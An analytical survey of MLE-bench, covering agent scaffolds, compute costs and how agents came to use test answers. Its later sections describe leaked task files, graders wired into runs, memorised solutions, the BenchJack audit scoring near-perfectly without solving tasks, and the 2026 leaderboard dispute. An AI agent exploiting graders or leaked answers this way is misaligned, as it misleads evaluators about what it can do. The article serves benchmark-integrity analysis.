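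The number of medals sometimes fell. AIDE chooses its best solution without access to the test answers, so it sometimes replaced a solution that deserved a medal with one that only looked better. Longer runs give an agent more chances both to find a good solution and to make this mistake.

Six separate attempts of up to 24 hours each, at most 144 hours in total, reached 17.0%, against 11.8% for a single 100-hour run. Separate attempts seem a better use of time, but the comparison favors them because the best of the six was chosen using the hidden answers, while AIDE had to pick its own best solution in the 100-hour run. In a fair test, AIDE would also choose among the six, but Chan and colleagues don't report such a test.

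### What a run costs

Running one seed of the full benchmark takes 1,800 GPU-hours (75 competitions at 24 hours each). A single machine would need 75 days for one seed and 225 days for the recommended three, so evaluators run many competitions in parallel. For one seed, o1-preview in AIDE processed an average of 127.5 million input tokens (word fragments) and generated 15.0 million output tokens, or 1.7 million and 200,000 per competition.

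| | One seed | Three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time, all 75 competitions | 1,800 hours | 5,400 hours |
| GPU time, Lite | 528 hours | 1,584 hours |
| Tokens read by o1-preview, all 75 | 127.5 million | 382.5 million |
| Tokens written by o1-preview, all 75 | 15.0 million | 45.0 million |

Newer agents may need more or less than the usual time and hardware. MLEvolve's default limit is 12 hours per competition, half the usual 24. Li and colleagues, who reported the 80.0% result, allowed 36 hours for five of the competitions. They also let the agent run up to eight experiments at once on each competition, each as a separate job on an H100, a much faster GPU than the A10. Each of their medal rates comes from a single pass through the 75 competitions, so it has no standard error.

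An evaluator without enough compute to run three seeds of every competition must run fewer seeds or fewer competitions. Chan and colleagues suggest running Lite, which needs less than a third of the GPU time and allows a fair comparison with other agents' Lite scores. They add that evaluators could reduce compute further by cutting the time or hardware for these lighter competitions, but warn that the agent may then do worse.

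## How agents raised the medal rate

As the best medal rate rose from 17% to 80%, models, scaffolds and hardware all changed, often in the same paper, so we can't tell from the scores alone which change mattered. The table shows some of the main results on all 75 competitions. It omits entries whose developers acknowledged using leaked answers.

| Date | Agent | Model | Hours per competition | Medal rate (%) |
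|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1 |
| Mid-2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Mid-2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6 |
| November 2025 | MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 44.0 |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4 |
| June 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 65.3 |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 70.2 |
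| August 2026 | Praxist | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 (36 for five) | 80.0 |

All of these agents write many complete programs, score each one on validation data and use the scores to decide what to try next. They differ in how they make that decision and in what they tell the model when they ask for a new program.

### AIDE's tree of programs

AIDE treats machine-learning engineering as a search for the program with the best validation score. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe a tree in which every node is a complete Python script. A fixed rule in the scaffold picks the script to work on, and the model then does one of three things:

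- It drafts a new program from scratch, starting with a brief plan.
- It debugs a program that crashed, using the error message.
- It improves a working program by making exactly one change, so that the effect of the change on the score is measurable.

AIDE first writes a set number of draft programs. After that, it debugs a crashed program if one still has repair attempts left, and otherwise improves the program with the best score. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes a version that chooses between debugging and improving at random. AIDE gives the model a summary of earlier attempts because the full history would eventually become too long for the model to take in.

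Here is how such a search might go on the Reddit competition, where the task is to predict which comments break a rule. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Step | Action | Program | Validation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft A | Word counts and a logistic regression | 0.71 |
| 2 | Draft B | A small language model trained further on the comments | Crashed |
| 3 | Draft C | Similarity of each comment to the rule and the examples | 0.78 |
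| 4 | Debug B | The same language model with the error fixed | 0.76 |
| 5 | Improve C | Adds the number of web links | 0.80 |
| 6 | Improve step 5 | Replaces the logistic regression with decision trees | 0.79 |

Step 6 made the score slightly worse, so AIDE would submit the program from step 5 if time ran out now, and otherwise start step 7 from it. This rule is called greedy because it always works on the best-scoring program so far. AIDE therefore spends little time on weak programs, but it also would not return to the language model from step 4 as long as C's branch stayed ahead, even if one more change would have brought that model's score to 0.85.

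Even this simple search was clearly better than letting a model follow its own plan. Jiang and colleagues compared AIDE with AutoGPT, a general agent that writes a plan and carries it out, using GPT-4 Turbo for both. On 16 tabular competitions, AIDE beat 51% of human competitors on average and AutoGPT beat 32%.

### Separating the search from the edits

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would do better with a more sophisticated search than a greedy rule. They divided an agent into a search policy, which chooses which program to work on, and operators, which are editing operations such as draft, debug and improve that turn existing programs into new ones. Their software, AIRA-dojo, can change either part without changing the other.

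One alternative to greedy search is Monte Carlo tree search, which gives a bonus to branches it has rarely visited. Starting at the root of the tree, it repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

*Q*(*v*) + *c* √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

*Q*(*v*) is the average score in branch *v*, rescaled so that the worst score seen so far is 0 and the best is 1. *N*(*v*) is the number of visits to the branch, *N*(*u*) is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. (The full formula also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

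If draft B and its repair count as one visit in the Reddit example, branches A, B and C have one, one and three visits, and their rescaled averages are 0, 0.56 and 0.89. With *c* at 0.25, the totals are 0.32, 0.87 and 1.07, so the search stays with C. With *c* at 0.75, they are 0.95, 1.51 and 1.44, so the search returns to B, the language model.

Toledo and colleagues tried several values of *c* with AIDE's original operators on MLE-bench Lite and found only marginal differences. Evolutionary search didn't help either. They attribute this to the operators, since searching more widely gains little if the model keeps proposing similar programs.

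They therefore rewrote the operators. When the model drafts or improves a program, it now gets only the other attempts made from the same starting point, which encourages variety. When it debugs, it gets the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that it doesn't undo a fix and then repeat it. They also prompt the model for simple programs at first and more elaborate ones later.

With greedy search and the model DeepSeek-R1, the new operators raised the medal rate on Lite from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching to Monte Carlo tree search then raised it to about 47%. More of the paper's headline increase, from 39.6% to 47.7%, therefore came from the new operators than from the search policy.

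ML-Master also uses Monte Carlo tree search. It scored 29.3% on the full benchmark in 12 hours, compared with AIDE's 17.1% in 24 hours. But ML-Master ran on DeepSeek-R1 and AIDE ran on o1-preview, so the difference in scores doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

### Outside knowledge, populations and memory

A language model tends to start from methods that were common in its training data, which may be out of date. Google's MLE-STAR begins with a web search for models that suit the task and builds its first program from what it finds. It then changes or removes one part of the program at a time to see which part affects the validation score most, and concentrates its edits there. AIDE's improve step leaves the model to choose which part to edit.

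Other agents keep a population of programs and create new ones from it. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) runs eight agents at once, each with its own GPU. Whenever an agent is free, the scaffold gives it a parent program to improve or, 15% of the time, two parents to combine. The scaffold picks parents at random but strongly favours the best, so ideas from weaker programs can still be used. In a population of *N* programs, the chance of picking the *r*th-best program is proportional to (*N* − *r* + 1)⁵. With five programs, the best would be picked 71% of the time, the second 23% and the third 5%.

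MLEvolve extends tree search by letting the model draw on programs from anywhere in the search. In ordinary tree search, a discovery in one branch doesn't help the others. If a branch goes several steps without improving, the model reviews that branch's recent attempts. If that doesn't help, the model can look at the best programs in other branches. When the whole search stalls, it starts a new branch that combines ideas from several old ones. MLEvolve also concentrates its effort on fewer branches as time runs out, from the equivalent of about 4.8 early in a run to 2.8 near the end.

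The agent's memory has two parts. One stores the plans, results and errors from the current competition, and the agent can search it when planning a change or when it runs into a familiar error. The other is a prepared collection of models suited to each type of task, drawn from open-source code and competition websites.

ML-Master 2.0 carries lessons from one task to another. Its medal rate of 56.4% is nearly double that of the first ML-Master, but it also used a newer model and had twice as much time, so nobody can tell from the two scores how much these lessons contributed.

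To resume earlier work, an agent may need its trained models and processed data as well as a text summary. *ScienceFlow* therefore saves the entire working folder at each result and lets the agent return to any saved version. In a competition to tell icebergs from ships in radar images, the agent first trained neural networks and reduced its validation loss (lower is better) from 0.1100 to 0.1025. Further work on the networks didn't help. The agent restored an earlier folder and tried decision trees on the networks' outputs, then returned to another saved version when it stopped making progress. It eventually reduced the loss to 0.0597 without retraining everything.

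Praxist organises the work in generations of parallel agents, as *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes. Each agent starts with a written plan that states what change it will test and which results would count for or against it. After the experiments, the system records what worked, what failed and what remains uncertain. Several instances of the model, with roles such as "Builder" and "Skeptic", then review these findings and decide which directions the next generation should continue, check or abandon.

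### Choosing the final submission

An agent may finish with hundreds of programs, but it can submit the predictions of only one. It usually chooses the program with the highest validation score. That score depends partly on luck, and the highest of many scores is likely to be especially lucky.

Suppose that every program has a true AUC of 0.80 and that validation scores vary around it by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of 10 independent scores would average about 0.815, the best of 100 about 0.825 and the best of 500 about 0.830. The selected program's test score would still be about 0.80. Real programs differ in quality and often share validation data, so the size of the effect varies, but more attempts make an unusually lucky validation score more likely.

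Choosing a program that scored well by luck does harm only when it displaces a better one. In the Reddit example, the scores of the programs from steps 5 and 6 differ by only 0.01, and the program from step 6 might well do better on the test set.

Toledo and colleagues measured this loss on Lite. They let agents search as usual, then used the hidden test scores to pick the best program each agent had written. Medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, because the agents had written better programs than the ones they submitted. AIDE's validation scores kept rising over the 24 hours, while its true medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly.

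They also let the test scores guide the search. This brought no further gain for the agents using Monte Carlo tree search or evolutionary search. For the greedy agents, a better choice of final submission closed more than 60% of the gap on its own. Most of the loss therefore occurred when the agent chose its final submission, after it had done the engineering.

Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted their programs too closely to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, many of them from the same team, later argued that the main cause was inconsistent evaluation. In AIDE and similar agents, each program computes its own validation score, so one program may get an easy split of the data and another may contain a bug that gives it a perfect score.

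The remedy is to split the original training data once and use the same split for every program. Agents train on 80% of the data. The scaffold uses 10% to score programs during the search and the last 10% to choose the submission. It hides the answers for both parts from the agents. On a 30-competition subset of MLE-bench, this raised the medal rate after 24 hours from 46.5% to 57.8%. After 72 hours, the rate was 61.1%, compared with 47.5% when programs scored themselves.

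It made little difference whether the scaffold chose the submission using the data that had guided the search or the last 10%. If the agents had been overfitting to the search data, using those data should have done clear harm, so this is good evidence that noise was the main problem in these runs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still appear with more compute. The experiment also changed several things together, including who computes the score and whether the agent can see the answers, so it can't show which change helped most.

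### Results from the second half of 2026

Praxist's 80.0% medal rate comes from 60 medals, 49 of them gold. Li and colleagues compared Praxist with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8 on the same pool of machines. Claude Code won 55 medals (73.3%), 34 of them gold. The recorded cost of the models was $3,054 for Praxist (about $51 per medal) and $38,370 for Claude Code (about $698 per medal).

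Claude Code and Praxist were closer in their scores than in their gold medal counts. In the 70 competitions where both had a score, Claude Code did better in 36 and Praxist in 33, and they tied in one. Claude Code had no accepted score in the other five, which counted as failures. Praxist also used a different and much cheaper model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its method from the effect of the model.

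A bigger concern is how Li and colleagues selected Praxist's results. For each competition, they report the highest-scoring "official" attempt that passed an integrity review. If they ranked attempts by their scores on the hidden test answers, the 80.0% benefits from test-set feedback and is not comparable with a score from an agent that chose its own submission. ScienceFlow's 70.2% is lower but easier to interpret, because its agent never received test scores and the figure averages three runs.

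Improving the model itself is another approach. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, specifically for this kind of work. It has 35 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), of which it uses about 3 billion at a time. On Lite, with 12 hours per competition, its medal rate rose at each stage of training:

| Training stage | Medal rate on Lite (%) |
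|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9 |
| After examples of general coding and tool use | 47.0 |
| After examples of machine-learning and scientific work | 62.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.7 |

The second set of examples came from 636 runs by stronger models. If a run got much worse after its best submission, Du and colleagues cut off the rest so that the small model wouldn't learn from it. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model ran experiments on its own and received a reward after each one. The reward was −1 for a crash, about 1 for a bronze or silver medal and about 2 for a gold, with small adjustments if the result was better or worse than the previous one. Every decision made since the previous experiment received the same reward.

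These frequent rewards seem to matter, since two standard methods that give rewards only after the whole run finishes reached 56.1% and 60.6%, slightly worse than the model before reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues removed competitions that overlap with MLE-bench from the training tasks, but much of the training still used other Kaggle competitions, so the model had learned this format as well as the underlying skills.

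They also ran larger models in MLExpert's scaffold, which leaves the choice of experiments to the model, and ran most of them again in a general coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex:

| Model | In MLExpert's scaffold (%) | In a general coding agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9 | 42.4 (Claude Code) |
| MLExpert | 72.7 | 69.7 (Claude Code) |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7 | 72.7 (Claude Code) |
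| GLM-5.3 | 72.7 | 77.3 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 68.2 (Codex) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3 | 72.7 (Codex) |

One competition is worth 4.5 points on Lite, so the four large models are at most one medal apart in MLExpert's scaffold and two apart in the general coding agents. These gaps are too small to show that any of the four is better than the others. Strong models can now win medals in roughly 68 to 77% of these easier competitions without a scaffold built for Kaggle. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest in the comparison, so the best scores now possible may be higher than those in the table.

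### Which changes produced the gains

An ablation removes or replaces one component and keeps the rest of the system the same, which makes it the best way to find out what that component contributes. The table collects ablations and similar comparisons, including one from *MARS* (2026), which reran AIRA-dojo with two generations of Google's Gemini model. The AIRA2 figures are for 24 hours on the 30-competition subset.

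| Change | Agent and competitions | Before (%) | After (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | AIRA-dojo, 15 high-complexity | 20.0 | 31.1 | *MARS* |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | AIRA2, 30 | 57.8 | 72.2 | Hambardzumyan and colleagues |
| New software environment and hardware | AIDE with o1-preview, Lite | 35.2 | 45.9 | Toledo and colleagues |
| One GPU to eight | AIRA2, 30 | 41.1 | 57.8 | Hambardzumyan and colleagues |
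| Building on earlier programs | AIRA2, 30 | 45.9 | 57.8 | Hambardzumyan and colleagues |
| Returning to saved folders | ScienceFlow, Lite | 66.7 | 80.3 | *ScienceFlow* |
| Sharing ideas across branches and narrowing the search | MLEvolve, Lite | 68.2 | 81.8 | *MLEvolve* |
| Memory and prepared knowledge | MLEvolve, Lite | 68.2 | 81.8 | *MLEvolve* |

These gains can't be added together, because the components depend on one another. They are also imprecise. The MLEvolve figures, for example, correspond to 15 and 18 medals in 22 competitions, and part of that difference could be chance.

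Better models account for a large part of the progress, at least on harder competitions. With Gemini 3 Pro, AIRA-dojo also produced valid files in 98% of its attempts, up from 82%. Two agents that work quite differently also scored about the same when both used Gemini 2.5 Pro. MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5 scored 44.0%, and FM-Agent, which uses evolutionary search, scored 43.6%. But a newer model is not always better. In Toledo and colleagues' tests on Lite, AIDE did better with o1-preview than with the later o3.

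The method still matters when the model is the same. According to *MLEvolve*, agents with Gemini 3 Pro ranged from 50.7% (Leeroo) to 62.7% (MARS+) on the full benchmark. Unequal hardware may explain some of that range. It also makes AIDE's gain in AIRA-dojo hard to interpret. Toledo and colleagues used more reliable software and an H200, a much more powerful GPU than the standard A10. Together, these changes added 10.7 points with the same model and search method, more than the new operators added later.

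Extra GPUs are most useful when agents can build on one another's work. When AIRA2 used eight GPUs to run separate attempts from scratch, its results soon stopped improving, at about the level that one GPU eventually reached with evolutionary search. Most of the benefit came from the first four GPUs, which reached a medal rate of 55.6%, compared with 57.8% for eight.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that running an agent on several GPUs in parallel is more efficient as well as faster. With the same 24 GPU-hours, the agent beat 59.9% of human competitors on average when it used eight GPUs and 56.8% when it used one. But its medal rate was higher with one GPU (41.1%) than with eight (38.9%), and both differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The evidence for greater efficiency is stronger in longer runs. At 144 GPU-hours, the eight-GPU lead in human competitors beaten grew to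 7.5 points.

The contribution of outside knowledge is the least certain. MLEvolve's ablation removed the prepared knowledge and the record of the current competition together, so it measures only their combined effect. Toledo and colleagues found that AIDE did almost equally well without its summary of earlier attempts. The value of memory therefore probably depends on what the agent stores and when the model receives it.

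### The need for a quick, reliable score

All these methods need a score to tell which of two attempts is better. AIDE uses the score to pick the next program, Monte Carlo tree search uses it to compare branches, and evolutionary search uses it to choose parents. MLExpert's training turns it into a reward.

The agent also needs this number quickly. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one experiment at a time can test only about 1 to 20 programs a day on heavy tasks, too few for a deep search. Li and colleagues suggest that this also explains some of Praxist's weaker results, in competitions where each round of training takes a long time.

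On MLE-bench, an agent can get a validation score within minutes or hours because the organisers have supplied the answers for the training data and chosen the metric. If a hospital has not yet decided what to predict, an agent can't compute a validation score, even with more GPUs or a better search policy.

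## Checking whether an agent had access to the answers

All these agents rely on validation scores because they have to work without the test answers. If an agent gets the answers anyway, its medals are no longer good evidence of engineering skill. The model may have trained on old solutions, or the agent may copy or look up a solution during the run. The task's files may reveal the answers, or the developers may let test scores influence the run. An evaluator can't detect any of this from the medal rate alone and needs the agent's code and logs, its results for each competition, or a second run under different conditions.

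### Solutions in the training data

Kaggle's competition pages, winning solutions and much of its data are public, so a model's web training data probably includes some of them. An agent that can reproduce what it learned about how people won a competition may do much better on it than on an equally hard problem without a public solution. Chan and colleagues ran two experiments to look for this effect in GPT-4o.

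In one, they measured how familiar the model was with each competition. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it saw in training. For a document of *T* tokens, the team defined

familiarity = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_T) / *T*

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. They calculated this for each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, in which winners typically explain their methods. They then compared it with GPT-4o's results, rescaled so that the sample submission counts as 0 and the gold threshold as 1. They found no correlation.

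The measure is rough because a model can easily predict a post full of stock phrases even if it wasn't trained on that post, and it may have learned a winning method from code or articles outside those six pages. The result is evidence against a strong effect, but it can't rule out a subtle one.

In the other experiment, the team rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand to make the competitions harder to recognise. They removed each competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the task did not strictly require. If GPT-4o had been matching familiar problems to remembered solutions, its medal rate should have fallen. The rate was 8.5 ± 0.6% with the original descriptions and 8.4 ± 1.0% with the rewritten ones, over ten seeds.

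Given these standard errors, the true drop could be as large as about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. Rewording the descriptions also leaves the data unchanged, so a model might still recognise a competition from its column names. The experiment does show that most of GPT-4o's medals did not depend on recognising the description.

We can't infer much about the models of 2026 from either result. GPT-4o often failed to produce a valid file, and an agent that struggles to get code running gains little from remembering a winning strategy that a stronger model could carry out. Developers have also since published their agents' solutions to these same tasks, so there is more to remember. For example, *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (hundredwz, 2026) links to the code that the LoongFlow agent wrote for every competition in which it won a medal. A model trained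 after that may have seen finished programs for MLE-bench's own versions of the tasks.

Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models. They tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the service kept blocking its output as "recitation", meaning text that repeats existing material. Ordinary boilerplate code may have set off the filter, so the blocking is only a hint that the model had memorised solutions.

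Finding out whether a current model has seen the answers requires testing that model. Repeating the familiarity study requires the model's token probabilities, while the test with rewritten descriptions only requires running the agent again, with enough seeds to detect a drop of a few points. One can also compare the model's results on MLE-bench with its results on competitions that ended after its training cutoff. A lower score on the newer competitions would suggest contamination, although they may also be harder. Chan and colleagues suggest regularly adding new competitions to the benchmark to reduce contamination, but the 75 have stayed the same since 2024.

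### Copied and retrieved solutions

The benchmark's code includes two tools for catching agents that break its rules. One is Dolos, a plagiarism detector that teachers use on students' programs. It ignores the names of variables and functions, so renaming them does not hide a copy. It breaks each program into overlapping sequences of 23 tokens and measures what share of them two programs have in common. Chan and colleagues compare an agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for the competition. If the similarity to any notebook is above 60%, they disqualify the attempt and review it by hand. None of the medal-winning submissions in their 2024 experiments was over the limit.

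The other tool uses a language model to review the agent's logs and code. It checks whether the agent wrote the predictions itself instead of using a trained model, called another language model for help, or tried to access data, code or other resources without permission.

In the 2024 experiments, the tool flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as written by hand and 11.8% of Llama's for trying to reach unauthorised resources. People reviewed every flag and found only false alarms. The tool can therefore narrow down what a person has to read, but its flags are weak evidence of cheating. The experiments also give no estimate of how many real violations the tool would miss, since the reviewers found none.

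Both tools look for visible acts, such as copying code or opening a forbidden page. An agent can also reuse the idea behind a winning solution but write its own code, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to detect.

A dispute in spring 2026 shows how difficult it is to check whether an agent had access to the answers. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted scores for Cobra Agent, built by the company Dalpha. One of its medals was in AI4Code, a competition where the code cells of a programming notebook are given in the right order and the competitor has to place the text cells among them. Cobra Agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861, just above the bronze threshold of 0.853. A commenter who went through all 190 AI4Code results from other agents found none above 0.836.

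Dalpha then published some of the agent's code, and the commenter found six design choices in it that matched the first-place solution from 2022. For instance, both predict each text cell's relative position and feed the entire notebook to the model at once. The second-place team's design was quite different. The commenter stressed that the matches did not imply anything improper, because a model trained on public Kaggle pages could reproduce the approach from memory. BenMyoung had said earlier that the agent chose its design through quick experiments on small samples of the data.

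The evidence fits both accounts. Some of the six choices follow fairly naturally from the problem, but the agent matched one particular winner on all six and reached a score no other agent had, so some influence from that solution is likely. The commenter asked whether anyone had run Dolos on the code. A low similarity score would not have ruled out influence, since Cobra Agent's published code uses a different language model from the winner's and could share the whole strategy without sharing many lines. The agent's full logs would be more useful because they would show whether it tried several designs or went straight to the winning one, but Dalpha did not plan to release them.

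Borrowing an idea in this way is fine in ordinary work, where it is useful to know what has worked before. But it can make a benchmark score overstate how well an agent would do on new problems, because most of them have no published winning solution to remember.

### Knowledge collected from other competitions

An agent that searches the web or consults prepared notes may find the winning solution to the task it is attempting. Jin and colleagues point out that MLE-STAR's developers do not report restricting its web search to material about other tasks, and that MLEvolve's developers do not report whether its prepared knowledge excludes the competitions used to test it. Leaked solutions could therefore have affected either score, though these gaps in reporting are not evidence that either agent used one.

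Some developers exclude the tested competitions by name, but material from a later competition can still contain an earlier one's solution. Jin and colleagues give the example of the AI Mathematical Olympiad's first and second Progress Prizes on Kaggle. The second builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first contest's winner. An agent tested on the first prize could therefore learn part of the winning solution from notes about the second.

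MLE-bench's 75 tasks include series of related contests, such as the Herbarium plant-identification contests of 2020, 2021 and 2022. The order of the tasks matters for an agent that carries lessons from one to the next, as ML-Master 2.0 does. An agent that works from 2020 to 2022 gains experience much as people do. If it works backwards, it could enter an earlier contest already knowing methods that were developed from that contest.

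To study outside knowledge without this problem, Jin and colleagues built MLE-InsightBench from 160 Kaggle competitions in 12 subject areas. They test the agent on one target competition from each area and use the other 148 as sources of advice. A source can't be a competition that the target could have influenced, whether as a later edition or through reused solutions. Earlier editions are allowed, since a human competitor would know them too. The AI system that collected the advice had web access, but a blocklist of 1,985 address patterns kept it away from pages linked to the targets. The agent that did the tasks had no web search.

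Even this filtered advice raised the agent's average score across the 12 targets from 0.302 to 0.676, on a scale where 0 is the worst run of a task in the main comparison and 1 is the best. Because the scale depends on those runs, the rise does not translate into medals. One target was to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels would produce and use, when the latest figures arrive two days late. Without advice, one run relied on figures it would not yet have had, and its average error went from 29 in validation to 234 on the test set. A run with advice from four other forecasting competitions, none of them about energy, allowed for the delay, and its error was 32 in validation and 57 on the test set.

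An agent can therefore gain a lot from outside knowledge without seeing the target's solution, so a high score from an agent with a knowledge base is not suspicious in itself. But the developers need to say which competitions the knowledge came from and check for later editions of the same competition as well as matching names. The rule also does not affect what the underlying model learned in training. Jin and colleagues chose recent targets to reduce the risk from training data and acknowledge that it remains.

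### Tasks that leak their own answers

Four of the 75 tasks include extra information that reveals some or all of the test answers. They are a gesture-recognition task, a task on locating smartphones by satellite, the kidney-tissue task and a task on predicting which requests for free pizza will succeed. OpenAI lists all four among the known problems in the benchmark's code repository. In at least three of them, an agent can get a perfect or nearly perfect score with very little work.

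An agent may benefit from leaked information without intending to cheat, because a program that trains on everything in the folder can pick up the leak. The same accidental leakage happens with business and clinical data.

Medals on four tasks add 5.3 percentage points to an agent's medal rate on the full benchmark. Only one of these, the pizza task, is in MLE-bench Lite, where a medal adds 4.5 points. Access to the answers for these tasks could have raised an agent's medal rate by at most these amounts, since a good agent might have won some of the medals without it.

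The simplest check is to recalculate the score without the four tasks. Suppose an agent won medals in 60 of the 75 competitions, including all four of these, for a medal rate of 80.0%. Excluding the four tasks gives 56 out of 71, or 78.9%, and counting them as failures gives 56 out of 75, or 74.7%. With enough compute, one can also remove the leaked information and rerun the four tasks to see how the agent does without it.

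Individual scores can also reveal a leak that a medal rate would hide. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article favourable to a competing agent, reports that an agent called Disarray had an error of 0.0 on a satellite-positioning task. A phone's readings are too noisy to give a perfect position, so a score like that points to a leak.

The grading system can also have weaknesses. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditing tool called BenchJack on ten agent benchmarks, including MLE-bench, and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

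### How test scores can influence a run

The evaluator has the hidden answers for grading, so a developer can easily connect the grader to the agent during the run. The run uses test-set feedback if the agent sees its test score after every program it writes, or if the scaffold stops the run once the grader reports a medal.

Stopping at the first medal has the same effect on the medal rate as picking the best program by its hidden score, even though the agent learns only whether each program earned a medal. In either case, the agent gets a medal if any program it wrote deserved one, so the result is a pass@k score, with *k* equal to the number of programs graded.

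Telling an agent when it has earned a medal can raise its score a lot. Suppose an agent writes ten unrelated programs, each with a 20% chance of a medal. Its chance of a medal is 20% if it submits one at random, but 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if it can stop at the first success. The real gain is smaller because programs from the same run resemble one another and agents choose better than at random. Toledo and colleagues gained 9 to 13 points on Lite just by using the hidden scores to choose the final submission, so a medal signal that only stops the run may give much of the same benefit.

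### The leaderboard dispute of 2026

Developers submit results to MLE-bench's leaderboard on GitHub, where anyone can comment on a submission and OpenAI's maintainers decide whether to accept it. In February 2026, the user hundredwz submitted a medal rate of 62.66% for an agent called LoongFlow and published its code. Another user, AtrixTang, read the code and found that LoongFlow graded every candidate program against the hidden answers and used the score to decide which programs to develop further. AtrixTang compared this to training on the test set and asked for such entries to go on a separate leaderboard.

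A third user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could tell whether agents with unpublished code did the same. JunnHuo suggested labels showing which entries had public code and which avoided test-set feedback. AtrixTang replied that labeling a practice discloses it but doesn't make it valid.

The maintainer joe-needham replied that developers did not have to provide source code or full details of their methods, and accepted the LoongFlow entry on February 20. OpenAI also accepted Disarray's score of 77.78%. Disarray's team had reported using test-set feedback but had published no code that would show how.

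OpenAI then added a "Known Leakage" column to the leaderboard and marked both entries. According to the column's footnote, OpenAI marks an entry only when its developers state that their agent uses leaked test labels, so an empty cell does not mean that anyone has checked for leakage.

Disarray scored 16 points higher than MLEvolve, the best unmarked entry at the time, and the four leaking tasks could account for at most 5.3 of those points. The rest must come from test-set feedback, a better agent, or both. Disarray combined four strong models from three companies, so some real advantage is plausible, but nobody can tell how much each factor contributed without the code or a run that had no test-set feedback.

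Machine Heart reports that on March 23 OpenAI moved the marked entries to a separate list. That left Baidu's Famou-Agent 2.0 in first place with 64.44%.

Within days, a critic who had reviewed the published code and papers for the remaining entries argued that at least two agents still on the main leaderboard had also used test scores. Famou-Agent's published code graded each program on the hidden test set, added a bonus for each medal, and used the total to decide which programs to build on. The critic found no scoring on validation data in the code's history. The Leeroo agent that scored 50.67% stopped as soon as the grader reported a medal, which its developers had disclosed in their paper.

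The Famou-Agent team had already denied this and said its agent received feedback only from a separate validation set. Machine Heart likewise reports that the 64.44% score involved no private feedback. But the team had emptied its code repository on March 15, after the February objections, and had not published any code that supported the denial.

The critic's evidence is strong for the code that was public but weaker for the 64.44% score, because that code was an example for a single competition and, according to BenMyoung, belonged to the agent's first version. Famou-Agent's scores are best treated as unverified, which weakens comparisons that rely on them, such as the near-tie between FM-Agent and MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5.

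The critic also argued that OpenAI was discouraging disclosure, because it had moved the two teams that were open about test-set feedback while teams that disclosed less kept their places. Of the 28 entries on the main leaderboard, only 15 had published a complete implementation, 8 had published part of their material and 5 had published no code or paper. The critic wanted a single leaderboard with columns for test-set feedback, outside knowledge and hardware, since the entries also differed in computing power and running time.

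Such columns would give readers much more information than a ranking alone. But a table sorted by medal rate would still put scores obtained with the test answers above scores obtained without them, which is why AtrixTang wanted two lists. Either way, someone has to find out which entries used test scores, and 13 of the 28 had no complete code to read.

Even published code may not be enough to establish what an agent saw. In the Cobra Agent discussion, a commenter noticed that the agent's tool for checking submission files ran the full grading command, which reports scores and medals, instead of the official checker, which reports neither. BenMyoung replied that the tool discarded the result and told the agent only whether the file was valid. The published code was consistent with this, but it depended on an internal component that Dalpha had not released. Readers could have settled the question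 directly with a log of what the agent saw after each call. The agent called the tool five times or fewer in some runs and more than twenty times in others.

### The pause and later scores

OpenAI paused new submissions to the leaderboard on April 24, 2026. According to Jin and colleagues, it was still paused in October, and the pause was meant to ensure fair and comparable results, partly because of worries about agents' use of outside knowledge. Developers have since published new scores in their own papers without going through the leaderboard, including Praxist's 80.0% and ScienceFlow's 70.2%. Readers of those papers have to check for themselves whether the agents had access to the answers.

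In *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, submitted during the pause, warlockee (2026) reports 20 medals in 22 competitions for an agent called Orze. warlockee states that the scaffold does not show the agent any signals from the hidden test set during its runs. Developers could meet that condition and still use test scores to choose the best of several finished runs. Whether this happened with Praxist is an open question. For Orze, warlockee adds that the agent's internal validation scores determined the submissions.

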